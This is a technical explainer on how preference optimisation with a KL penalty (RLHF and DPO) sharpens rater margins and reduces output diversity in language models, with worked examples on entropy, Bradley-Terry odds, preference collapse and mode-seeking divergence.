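# Why preference optimisation narrows language model outputs and repeats phrases

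## Preference training and the kinds of repetition

A large language model is a program that takes a text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To respond to a prompt, it picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the response ends. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over complete responses to any prompt, and the reply a user reads is a single draw from that distribution.

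Developers shape that distribution in stages. Preference optimisation, one of the later stages, moves the model towards responses that people, or other models standing in for people, judged better than an alternative. After it, models tend to be more useful and less varied. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write stories and counted the names. On average, a model's most common name accounted for more than a fifth of its named characters, and Elara and Elias recurred across models. It is hard to tell whether preference optimisation causes such habits, partly because "repetition" can mean several different things.

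### Entropy, temperature and KL divergence

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is the sum, over all outcomes, of each probability multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of one over that probability. If a model naming a lighthouse keeper chooses Elara with 60% probability, Mara with 30% and Tom with 10%, the entropy is 1.30 bits. Three equally likely names would give 1.58 bits, the maximum for three outcomes, and a model that always answered Elara would have an entropy of zero. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of outcomes. Here it is 2.5, so the model's choice is about as varied as one among 2.5 equally likely names.

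Whoever runs the model chooses the sampling temperature, T, when generating text. It raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 each probability is squared before rescaling, which moves the three names to 78%, 20% and 2% and lowers the entropy to 0.86 bits. This is called "sharpening" because the gaps widen while the ranking stays the same. A temperature above 1 narrows the gaps. In practice the software applies temperature to each token, so it affects the probabilities of whole responses only indirectly. Temperature does not change the model itself, whereas training changes the probabilities that temperature then acts on. A fair comparison of two models therefore needs the same temperature for both.

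KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and its value depends on their order. KL(P‖Q) is the average of the logarithm of P's probability over Q's for each outcome, weighted by P's probabilities. Suppose a reference model ends a story happily or sadly with equal probability, and a trained model ends it happily 90% of the time. KL(trained‖reference) is 0.53 bits and KL(reference‖trained) is 0.74. If the trained model never writes a sad ending, KL(trained‖reference) is only 1 bit, but KL(reference‖trained) is infinite. Preference optimisation normally penalises KL(trained‖reference), the "reverse" KL, so the penalty for dropping an answer completely is finite.

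### The stages of training

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The resulting base model reproduces much of that text's variety, good and bad. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate example responses, which may come from people or other models. SFT raises the probability of these examples without comparing responses, so if the examples lack variety, the model's outputs can narrow before preference training begins.

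Each item of preference data consists of a prompt, two responses and a label that records which response the rater preferred. Developers like such data because judging two summaries is usually easier than writing a good one. The preference content is what the labels favour, and by how much. Raters might reward accuracy, length or familiar phrasing without intending to.

Training on labels requires some account of how rewards produce them. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and from which *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) still starts. Every response has a hidden score, its reward r, and the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is a logistic function of the gap between their rewards:

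P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. A 55-to-45 split among raters corresponds to a gap of 0.2. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change the probability. Because each response has a single reward, the formula cannot represent raters who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) adds that the formula gives how likely a preference is, but not how strong. A response that every rater finds slightly better gets the same labels as one that every rater finds far better.

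Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this formula to fit a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a score. Fitting it means finding the scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (traditionally one named PPO) raises the probability of whatever scored well. With no restraint, this would push the language model towards any text that happened to score highly, including text that the reward model scores wrongly. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

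average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

The reference model is the model before preference optimisation, usually the SFT model, and β is the penalty strength. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) set β to 0.05 in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, an early systematic study of the subject. At that setting, a response that has become ten times as probable as it was under the reference model loses about 0.12 points of reward. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of that size between two responses corresponds to raters splitting 53 to 47, so the restraint is fairly loose. The target distribution, which is the output distribution that would exactly maximise the whole objective, has a known formula.

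Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, treats β times the logarithm of (trained probability ÷ reference probability) as the reward of a response, and puts that quantity straight into the Bradley-Terry formula. For each pair, training then minimises

−log σ( β log[p(w)/p_ref(w)] − β log[p(l)/p_ref(l)] )

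where w is the preferred response, l the rejected one, and σ the logistic function. In plain terms, the preferred response has to gain on the rejected one, relative to where both started. DPO works from a fixed set of pairs and needs no sampling during training, yet its exact optimum is the same as RLHF's if the Bradley-Terry assumption holds. Each update gives most weight to pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. Without that weighting, as Rafailov and colleagues report, the model can degenerate.

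Many recent pipelines add reinforcement learning with checkable answers. A program scores the answers, for example by checking a sum or running tests on code, and no preference judgements are used. A finished model has often been through SFT, preference optimisation and this further stage, and its habits could come from any of them. The open Olmo 3 models are useful here because their developers released a checkpoint after every stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, report that the family's reasoning branch was trained on about 2.3 million SFT examples written by two other models, then on about 200,000 preference pairs, and then on about 105,000 prompts with checkable answers and no KL penalty.

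### Four things called repetition

Looping is repetition within a single response, where the model repeats a sentence or a few words until it reaches the length limit. One transcript is enough to show looping, but looping isn't evidence about variety between responses, since a model could loop on a different phrase every time.

Same-prompt repetition is similarity among answers to a single prompt, so it shows up only when someone samples that prompt many times. Kirk and colleagues measured it by drawing 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs, scoring the variety within each set of 16, and averaging the scores. Cross-prompt repetition is the recurrence of a phrase, name or construction in answers to unrelated prompts. They measured this by taking one output from each input and scoring the variety of the pooled set. Someone who asks a chatbot one new question a day will hardly ever notice same-prompt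 repetition, but may see cross-prompt repetition all the time.

Between-model similarity means that different models give the same answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports that two Qwen models, when asked for a social-media motto, both gave the line "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a phone case. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open but mention shared data and contamination by synthetic text as possibilities.

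These four come apart more easily than one might expect. Here are nine invented outputs, three draws for each of three requests:

| Request | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line of a sea story | Gulls quarrelled over the herring boats all morning. | Her lantern was a quiet testament to stubbornness. | Nobody in Port Ellis trusted the new pilot. |
| Blurb for a kettle | It boils two cups in under a minute. | Brushed steel, cork handle and no plastic anywhere. | This kettle is a quiet testament to patience. |
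| Toast to a retiring colleague | Thirty years here, a quiet testament to kindness. | Maria fixed every printer that we ever broke. | Raise a glass to our very worst timekeeper. |

The phrase "a quiet testament to" appears in answers to all three requests, although no two draws within a row share even a pair of adjacent words. Someone who tested the requests one at a time would therefore miss the repetition and judge the model to be very varied. The reverse can also happen, since a model might give one fixed answer to each request without any phrase appearing in more than one of those answers.

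### What each measure detects

The oldest measure, which also takes the least computation, is distinct n-grams, the number of different n-word sequences in a set of outputs divided by the total number of n-word sequences. Every row of the table scores 1.0, the maximum, for word pairs. Pooling all nine outputs lowers the score only to 57 out of 63, or 0.90, because the stock phrase is a small part of the pooled text. The same thing happens at scale. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested a way of choosing names that cut name repetition by 95%, but the share of distinct word pairs changed by no more than 0.008. Longer texts also repeat more by chance, so researchers usually correct for length. Distinct n-grams don't measure meaning either. On creative-writing prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that their n-gram score rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished reasoning model,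 while a score based on meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, which indicates that the finished model's stories were more alike even though their wording was more varied.

That second score is an embedding distance. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate network computes from a text, and texts with similar content get similar lists. Researchers compare every pair of outputs and average the result, often as a cosine similarity, where 1 means the lists point in the same direction and values near 0 mean they are unrelated. Jiang and colleagues found that the average similarity of one model's answers to one prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, against 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired responses. But three blurbs for a kettle will resemble each other whatever else they contain, because they are all about a kettle. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda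 and colleagues (2026) found that answers to the same prompt that express different ideas already have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that the random pairs are not a matched baseline. The original same-prompt pairs still exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs, but without human answers to the same prompts, nobody can say how much of that difference is peculiar to models. An embedding distance also does not show which phrase is recurring.

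One can instead group outputs by meaning and count the groups, or semantic clusters, but the count depends heavily on the method. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors on each of 12 topics; one clustering algorithm found 22 to 41 clusters per topic and another found 6 to 17. They also had a language model label what each metaphor about time compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses, yet the effective number of comparisons was 6.2, largely because some responses offered several metaphors. Among responses that gave only one, the effective number fell to 1.9. Two equally common ideas would also give an effective number close to two, so the share of the most common idea needs to be reported as well.

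The natural measure for a particular phrase is its rate, in occurrences per million words. "A quiet testament to" occurs three times in the 72 words of the table, or about 42,000 times per million, but a sample this short is too small to give a meaningful rate. To interpret a rate, one divides it by the phrase's rate in a named body of text, which gives the amplification ratio. A phrase with 40 occurrences per million words in model output and 2 in a collection of novels has a ratio of 20 relative to those novels. *Antislop* (2025) ranks words and phrases by how over-represented they are relative to a human baseline, and counts a pattern only if it arises from at least three separate prompts, which helps exclude words specific to one story, such as a character's name. Whether a phrase counts as overused can depend on the comparison text. *SlopBench* (2026) compares models with several types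 of human writing. In essays, the typical model uses product language such as "elevate" at least three times as often as humans do, but in emails it uses such language no more often than they do.

The probability that two draws match can be measured without a list of phrases, whereas a rate requires choosing the phrase in advance. With the lighthouse keeper's three names, this probability is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 46%. For a real sample of N names in which name i occurs c(i) times, Mozo Quesada and colleagues add up c(i) × (c(i) − 1) over all names and divide by N × (N − 1), which gives the probability that two characters picked at random share a name. When they banned each model's 20 most common names, matches on the familiar names almost disappeared, but the models repeated new names instead, and one used Hemlock 44 times. Counting only Elara would have missed this and made the ban look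 like a success. The measure requires a unit that software can extract and compare, which is easier for names than for sentence patterns. Schaeffer and colleagues note that people also produce matches, for instance when asked to complete "as busy as a".

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, try to avoid choosing a unit. They feed a set of responses to a base model in sequence and record how improbable the last response is under that model, given the earlier ones. Any shared pattern that the base model can pick up, whether in wording, topic or template, lowers the score. Random noise would otherwise score as highly diverse, so they multiply the result by how plausible each response is on its own. The score depends on which base model is used. With GPT-2, a coherent set of texts scored as more diverse than a scrambled one, but with the stronger Qwen2.5-3B the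 scrambled set scored higher.

Three questions remain. Why do outputs narrow under preference optimisation, even though the KL penalty should keep the model near a more varied starting point? Why can a phrase become more common in the model's outputs than in the texts it learned from? And how can anyone separate the effects of the optimiser, meaning the objective and the training process, from those of the preference content? Outputs alone cannot answer the last question, because a strong preference and an amplified weak one can produce the same text. If "a quiet testament to" becomes common after training, the raters may have liked it a great deal, or they may have favoured it by only 55 to 45, a reward gap of 0.2, which training then amplified.

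## The distribution that preference training aims for

The formula for the target distribution shows exactly how much variety the KL penalty preserves in a model trained to the optimum. Real training never quite reaches the optimum, but the target alone accounts for a good deal of narrowing.

### Deriving the target

Take one prompt and list every possible response y. Write p(y) for the probability that the model in training gives to that response, p_ref(y) for the reference model's probability, and r(y) for the reward. The objective is then

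Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log[p(y)/p_ref(y)]

where both sums run over all responses, the logarithm is natural, and the probabilities must add up to one. At the best p, moving a sliver of probability from one response to another cannot raise the total, because otherwise p would not be the best. An extra sliver must therefore be worth the same on every response. Differentiating with respect to p(y) gives its worth on response y:

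r(y) − β log[p(y)/p_ref(y)] − β

Setting this to the same constant for every response and rearranging gives

log p(y) = log p_ref(y) + r(y)/β + a constant

and taking exponentials gives the target, p*:

p*(y) = p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the same derivation with a Lagrange multiplier and describes the result as an exponential tilt of the base model. Because the reward is in an exponent, each extra point of reward multiplies a response's probability relative to the other responses by the same factor.

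An identity in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that the objective has no other optimum:

β log Z − (the model's score on the objective) = β × KL(p ‖ p*)

The left side is how far a model falls short of the best possible score. The divergence on the right is zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the unique best solution. Every gain on the objective brings the model closer to p* in reverse KL.

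### DPO has the same target

To show that DPO shares RLHF's target, Rafailov and colleagues solve the target formula for the reward:

r(y) = β log[p*(y)/p_ref(y)] + β log Z

Z is very expensive to compute, because it is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for all responses to one prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards, so Z cancels. The probability that a rater prefers A to B becomes

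σ( β log[p*(A)/p_ref(A)] − β log[p*(B)/p_ref(B)] )

which is the expression inside the DPO loss. Minimising the loss finds the model whose implied preferences fit the labels best. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, the best fit makes this expression equal 0.6, so the part in brackets must equal log 1.5. Dividing by β shows that the ratio of A to B must have grown by a factor of 1.5^(1/β) since the start of training. A DPO model fitted to 60–40 labels therefore does not learn to write A 60% of the time, unless β is 1 and the reference model was indifferent.

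The result assumes that the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters' preferences, that there are enough labels to estimate the split, that the network can represent p*, and that training finds the minimum. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that any reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry formula can be written in this form by adding a constant for each prompt. Adding these constants changes neither the preferences nor the target.

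### The odds between two responses

Z also cancels when one divides the target probability of A by that of B:

p*(A)/p*(B) = [p_ref(A)/p_ref(B)] × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

Under Bradley-Terry, the exponential of the reward gap is exactly the odds that a rater prefers A to B. So

p*(A)/p*(B) = [p_ref(A)/p_ref(B)] × (raters' odds for A over B)^(1/β)

The short write-up *Why does Reverse KL encourage mode collapse in RL?* (2026) shows that taking logarithms turns the right side into a sum of two terms. One is A's lead in log probability under the reference model, and the other is the reward gap divided by β.

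*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "Please suggest a drink", with coffee and tea as the two answers. Suppose raters prefer coffee 60 to 40, which is odds of 1.5, and the reference model suggests the two equally often. At β = 1, the target distribution matches the raters' split, so the probability of coffee is 60%. At β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and the probability of coffee is 98.3%.

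The jump is so large because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the change. At β = 0.1, every 0.07 points of reward gap (β times log 2) halves tea's odds against coffee. The gap is 0.41 points, so the optimum halves those odds almost six times from an even split.

The table gives the target's odds for the preferred response when the reference model is indifferent:

| Raters' split | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
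|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 1.04 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 | 55 to 1 |
| 55–45 | 1.2 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 55 to 1 | 520 million to 1 |
| 60–40 | 1.5 to 1 | 58 to 1 | 3,325 to 1 | 4 × 10^17 to 1 |

At β = 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, a 55–45 preference becomes 55 to 1. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which trains image models, sets β even lower, to 0.01 for generating images and 0.02 for editing them.

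These odds hold only if the rewards are on the Bradley-Terry scale. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the target as halving β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. For instance, the rewards in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* come from a judge's binary verdicts, so the last column does not give the odds for its models.

Developers don't always fix β in advance. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first work to apply RLHF to language models used a controller that adjusted β by at most 2% per step to keep the KL divergence near a chosen target. The best distribution for a given KL limit still has the same exponential form, with β at whatever value makes the KL divergence equal the limit.

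The formula also gives the reward needed to produce a chosen target. For any distribution q that gives some probability to everything the reference model can write, setting the reward of each response y to β log[q(y)/p_ref(y)] makes q the target. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* uses such a reward to get a target with two separate modes, so the objective allows variety. But at β = 0.1, a target that favours coffee 60–40 requires a reward difference of only 0.04, which corresponds to raters who split 51–49. Nobody adjusts the raters' preferences in this way, so ordinary margins become much larger in the target.

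### Equal rewards

If two responses have the same reward, the exponential factor is 1 and only the reference ratio remains. For example, if "coffee" and "tea" are equally rewarded and the reference model produces "coffee" nine times as often, the target distribution has the same nine-to-one ratio, whether β is 10 or 0.001. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that weakening the penalty therefore doesn't change the relative probabilities of equally rewarded responses.

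When a program checks the answers, every correct one usually gets the same reward. If a model can produce two valid proofs and starts out writing one of them 99% of the time, the target distribution keeps that 99-to-1 ratio. Training removes the wrong answers but leaves the imbalance among the correct ones.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat this property as desirable. In their example, a developer wants a dialogue system never to curse but otherwise to behave as before. The right target distribution excludes responses with curses and keeps all the others in their original proportions. A developer will want to keep the reference model's imbalance if it reflects sensible judgements about which responses suit the prompt. But training with equal rewards will also not remove an imbalance that comes from a quirk of the SFT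 examples.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose adjusting the rewards so that good responses have equal target probability. For responses A and B, this happens when the reward gap offsets the gap in reference probability, so that r(B) − r(A) = β log[p_ref(A)/p_ref(B)]. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), takes a good response that the reference model finds probable as an anchor and raises the rewards of less probable good responses until this condition holds. If the reference model favours another answer over tea by 9 to 1 and both have the same reward, tea needs a bonus of 0.22 at β = 0.1 to become equally probable. They report more diversity without loss of quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules. The method requires a way to decide which responses are good, which is easy for sums but harder for stories.

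The equal-reward result describes the exact optimum, which a limited model may not reach. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained toy models that choose each token based only on the previous one. Across eight random starting models, the share of valid outputs rose towards 100%, but entropy fell towards zero and the models moved away from the intended distribution. Toy models fitted directly to that distribution stayed much closer to it, though on average only 43% of their output was valid.

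### The penalty as a Bayesian update

Korbak and colleagues interpret the target formula as an application of Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior belief by the strength of the evidence and rescales the result to sum to one. The reference model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the strength of the evidence and p* is the posterior. On this view, preference optimisation updates the reference model on the information that its responses ought to score well. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof of the equivalence and notes that it was already known from earlier work that treats control as a form of inference.

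Without the penalty, training maximises only the average reward, so the best model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They stress that it would happen even with an exhaustive search and a reward that captured human preferences perfectly, because any probability given to a lower-scoring response reduces the average reward. Adding the penalty turns the task into matching a distribution, which in their view explains how models keep the fluency and diversity they started with.

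But Bayesian posteriors can be very narrow. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes β as setting the size of the update, with a strong penalty giving a modest update and a very weak one treating the reward as close to certain. In the coffee example, the target with β = 1 updates once on evidence that favours coffee by 1.5 to 1. With β = 0.1, it updates as though ten independent, equally strong pieces of evidence had all favoured coffee, although the raters supplied only one. So the Bayesian reading describes the target correctly but doesn't show that the update is reasonable, and Korbak and colleagues concede that it offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

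Outputs may be narrow because the target distribution is narrow, in which case better optimisation would bring the model closer to that target, or because training misses a varied target. *Conditioning Predictive Models* cautions that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the KL divergence reaches a chosen limit. A model whose training stops early may be some way from the target for its nominal β.

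### The full-support objection

Some researchers hold that the penalty makes collapse impossible. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) state this as a theorem in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. The target multiplies each reference probability by an exponential, which is always positive, so if the reference model gives every possible response a probability above zero (full support), the target does too. They conclude that the trained model cannot collapse to a deterministic distribution or one with low support. Rafailov and colleagues also credit the penalty with preventing collapse onto single high-reward answers, and *Auto-Rubric as Reward* makes a similar claim for a β of 0.01.

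The theorem is correct, but it doesn't protect variety in practice. At 58 to 1, tea still has a probability of 1.7%, so the target has full support over the two drinks, but its effective number of answers is 1.09, down from 1.96 for the raters' 60–40 split. In a sample of 16 responses, the number Kirk and colleagues drew for each input, there is a 76% chance that none suggests tea. At 60–40 the chance would be about 3 in 10,000. In the bottom right corner of the table, tea's probability is positive but so small that no user will ever see it suggested. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that the optimum concentrates near the highest-reward responses as the penalty strength goes to zero.

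The objection still fails if the direction of the KL penalty is reversed. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the reversed penalty also keeps every strategy possible but can still leave all but an arbitrarily small share of the probability on one. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains more accurately that maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse and the penalty only opposes it, so the outcome depends on how carefully developers tune the penalty.

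Collapse onto one exact text is rarer than the coffee example suggests. If a response is 100 tokens long and the reference model gives each token a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of about 1 in 10^30. For the target to produce that exact text half the time, when all the alternatives are equally good, raters would have to prefer it by 1,024 to 1 at β = 0.1, or by 32 to 1 at β = 0.05. Few responses are that much better than everything else. A much smaller preference is enough for one kind of response to dominate. If every answer that suggests coffee beats every answer that suggests tea by the same reward gap, the odds formula holds for the total probabilities of the two groups, and a 60–40 preference at β = 0.1 again gives 58 to 1. The target can therefore put almost all its probability on answers that suggest coffee while their wording still varies.

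### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues argue that standard RLHF can wipe out minority preferences even if nothing goes wrong in collecting the data or fitting the reward model. They call the extreme case preference collapse. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Raters disagree, and a model should reflect the proportions in which they do.
2. The reward model captures those proportions exactly.
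3. The language model can represent any distribution, and training finds the exact optimum.
4. Without a penalty, the optimum always gives the response with the higher reward, so a 51–49 split among raters becomes 100–0.
5. With the KL penalty, the optimum combines the raters' odds with the reference ratio. In general it matches the raters only if β is 1 and the reference model finds all responses equally probable.
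6. Real reference models are nowhere near indifferent. When Xiao and colleagues drew random pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two small models of the time, one response usually had nearly all of the pair's probability.

The trained model will therefore tend to give nearly all the probability to one side, however the raters were split. This follows algebraically from the odds formula. There is good evidence that raters disagree, since Korbak and colleagues cite two early RLHF projects in which raters agreed with each other on only 68% and 72% of comparisons. Assuming a perfect reward model and perfect training also strengthens the argument, because the objective is then the only possible cause of this imbalance.

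The evidence about reference models is the weak point. A response's probability shrinks rapidly with length, and Xiao and colleagues suspect that differences in length explain much of what they saw. If each token has a probability of one half, a 60-token answer that suggests tea is about a billion times less probable than a 30-token answer that suggests coffee. The model may still suggest the two drinks equally often, because there are so many more ways to write the longer answer. A large difference in probability between two responses therefore doesn't show that the model gives one opinion much more often than the other.

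The term also covers two different problems. Suppose the reference model favours tea over coffee by 9 to 1 and raters favour coffee 60–40. At β = 1, the target distribution gives tea a probability of 86%, because the raters' preference only slightly reduces the bias inherited from the reference model. At β = 0.1, it gives coffee 86%, because the raters' small margin is amplified to 58 to 1, which outweighs that bias. A more balanced reference model would reduce the inherited bias. A stronger penalty would reduce the amplification but make the inherited bias worse.

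Xiao and colleagues look for a penalty whose optimum matches the raters' split, giving each response probability exp(r(y)) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all responses. R(p) is the term added to the reward of a response with probability p. As before, moving a small amount of probability between responses must not change the objective at the optimum, so r + R(p) + p R′(p) must be equal for all responses. In the desired distribution, r equals log p plus a constant, so R(p) + p R′(p) = −log p + a constant. The solution is R(p) = −log p, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. The average of −log p is the entropy, so the corrected objective drops the reference model and adds the language model's entropy to the average reward, with a weight of exactly 1.

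Applying the corrected target directly worked badly. OPT-1.3B produced unnatural text, and its perplexity, roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step, rose from about 7 to more than 2,300. This happened because the corrected target counts every possible text separately. If coffee is preferred to tea 60–40, but there are two equally good ways to suggest tea and only one to suggest coffee, coffee gets only 43% of the probability. Similarly, a vast number of meaningless texts can take up most of the probability even if each one scores poorly. The standard target doesn't have this problem, because splitting an answer into several wordings also splits its reference probability.

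Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy term only to responses that are reasonably probable under the reference model, and keep a KL penalty for the rest. They measured success by the divergence between how the trained model and the reward model split probability between two responses. It fell from 2.23 to 1.57 in Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 in OPT-1.3B. But the corrected Llama model was less varied by their own measure, with entropy falling from 1.05 to 0.79. Its average response also grew from 108 to 254 tokens. The divergence is calculated from the probabilities of whole texts, so length affects it, as it does the evidence about reference models.

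### Whether a model should copy the raters' split

The preference-collapse argument is mathematics and measurement built on a value judgement, that a model's answers should match the distribution of human preferences. For many prompts, that judgement is wrong. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know that people believe it, but should not assert it in half of its answers. Xiao and colleagues accept this and ask for matching only where there is no single correct answer.

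On factual questions, the amplification can help when most raters recognise the right answer. If 60% of them do, a model that copies the raters is right 60% of the time, and the target at β = 0.1 is right 98% of the time. If 60% choose the wrong answer, the target is right less than 2% of the time. Raising the odds to a power adds no information about whether the majority is right.

Copying the split is also a doubtful policy for matters of taste. Suppose 60% of users want coffee and 40% want tea, and the model cannot tell which kind of user is asking. Always suggesting coffee pleases 60% of them, while suggesting coffee 60% of the time and tea 40% of the time pleases 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. The majority answer is therefore the better choice for a single suggestion to an unknown user. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge a related view, that users may care only about the single best output in tasks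 such as translation. They reply that the full distribution is still useful because it shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most probable output is often poor.

The case for variety is stronger when people see many outputs. A rater who compares two stories doesn't know that the heroine of the preferred one has the same name as the heroines of the last fifty. The label records which story was better on its own and doesn't penalise repetition. Someone who wants ten different story ideas needs variety, but a single comparison can't show that need. The split between raters doesn't show how much variety is needed either, since a 60–40 preference between two names doesn't imply that 60% of all heroines should have the more popular one.

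Sometimes a user wants to know how preferences are split. Xiao and colleagues imagine a restaurant chain deciding between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, where it matters whether customers favour one by 90 to 10 or the other by 80 to 20. If the chain asks a model to play the part of a thousand customers, the answers have to vary in the right proportions. They don't have to vary if the chain asks what customers prefer, because the model can give both percentages every time.

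A 60–40 split in preference labels can come from a difference in taste, from raters who got a fact wrong, or from two responses so alike that raters chose almost at random. The labels do not show which. Training normally applies the same β to all three, so it sharpens a 60–40 preference for coffee over tea as much as a 60–40 disagreement over the date of a battle.

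## What "mode-seeking" explains and what it does not

RLHF uses reverse KL divergence, which is "mode-seeking", meaning that a distribution fitted with it settles on one peak of its target and misses the others. This property comes from a textbook problem in which the fitted distribution cannot match its target, which may not be true of a language model. Many papers nevertheless attribute the loss of variety to it. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives it as a reason why preference training reduces diversity. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) goes further and states that in theory it forces a model onto a single high-probability solution.

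### One bell curve and two peaks

Call the target t and the distribution being fitted to it q. The two divergences are

reverse: KL(q ‖ t) = Σ q(y) log[q(y)/t(y)]

forward: KL(t ‖ q) = Σ t(y) log[t(y)/q(y)]

Reverse KL weights each outcome by how often q produces it, so outcomes that q never produces add nothing to the sum. Forward KL weights each outcome by how common it is in the target, so the divergence becomes very large when q almost never produces an outcome that is common there.

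Suppose the target is an equal mixture of two bell curves, centred at −3 and +3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The fit has to be a single bell curve, with any centre and width. One candidate is a narrow curve that sits on the right-hand peak. Another is a wide curve centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 3.16, which gives it the same mean and variance as the target. With natural logarithms, the divergences are:

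| Fitted curve | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, on one peak | 0.69 | 8.31 |
| Wide, across both peaks | 0.94 | 0.46 |

Reverse KL is lower for the narrow curve, and forward KL is lower for the wide one. No other single bell curve does noticeably better on either measure, though the mirror image of the narrow curve, on the left-hand peak, does equally well on reverse KL. The narrow curve's reverse KL is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, because the curve is twice as high as the target on the half it covers, and missing the other half adds nothing.

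The wide curve also fits the target poorly. A quarter of its samples fall between −1 and 1, where the target has only 2% of its probability. If the peaks were two good answers to a question, the wide curve would often produce something in between that matched neither.

This happens because one bell curve cannot have two peaks. If the fit may be a mixture of two bell curves, it can match the target exactly. Both divergences are then zero at the target and positive everywhere else, so they have the same best fit. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate this by replacing the bell curve with a table of separate probabilities for each outcome. Minimising either divergence then recovers both peaks.

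### The argument from a flexible model

GX-Chen and colleagues think that a large language model is more like the table than the bell curve. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Maximising reward with a reverse-KL penalty is the same as minimising the reverse KL from the model to the target distribution.
2. A model that can represent the target, and that training takes all the way to the optimum, will reproduce the target with all its peaks.
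3. The rewards, β and the reference model determine the shape of the target.
4. If the optimum is narrow, the cause must therefore lie in the rewards, β or the reference model, and a different way of measuring distance to the same target would not widen it.

In the coffee example at β = 0.1, a perfect forward-KL fit to the target would still suggest coffee 98.3% of the time.

Much of the confusion arises because the objective involves two divergences. The penalty measures the distance from the model to the reference model, while the whole objective amounts to a distance from the model to the target. The bell-curve example is about fitting a target, but researchers who propose forward KL as a remedy usually change the penalty.

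GX-Chen and colleagues test the theory by training a table of 100 tokens for 3,000 steps. Two groups of tokens earn high rewards, 0.75 and 1.0, but the reference model makes a token in the 0.75 group about 6.7 times as probable as one in the 1.0 group. The odds formula predicts that the two will be equally probable at β = 0.132. Consistent with this, the preference switched from the 0.75 group to the 1.0 group between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. The formula gives odds of only 1.3 to 1 for the 0.75 group at β = 0.15, and 1.8 to 1 for the 1.0 group at β = 0.10. So reverse KL can keep two peaks if the target has two. At β = 0.01, the target's odds would be about 10 billion to 1 for the 1.0 group, and the other peak would effectively vanish.

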